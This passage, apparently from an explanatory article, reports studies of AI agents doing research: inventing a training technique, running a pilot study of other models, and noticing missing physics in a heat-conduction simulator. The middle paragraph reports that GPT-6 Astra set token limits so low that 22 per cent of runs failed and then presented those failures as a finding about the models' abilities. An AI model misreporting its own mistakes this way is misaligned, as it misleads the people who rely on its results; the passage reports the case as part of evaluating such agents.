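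An experiment can show that an idea is poor, but the agent still has to come up with a good one. In a more ambitious task, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, but the best achieved only 15 per cent of the paper's improvement.

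Someone also has to interpret the experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. Astra set the models' token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though the evidence of the mistake was in its own results.

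Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of this skill in his newsletter. An agent has to work out how a sample of material conducts heat, using a simulator, the results of one experiment and four more experiments that it designs. It doesn't know that the simulator may leave out some physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and can discover this only by noticing that its measurements disagree with the simulation. When physics was missing, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the only models that gave reliable results at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning settings. Every agent had the same budget for experiments, so the difference probably came from how well the models designed and interpreted them.
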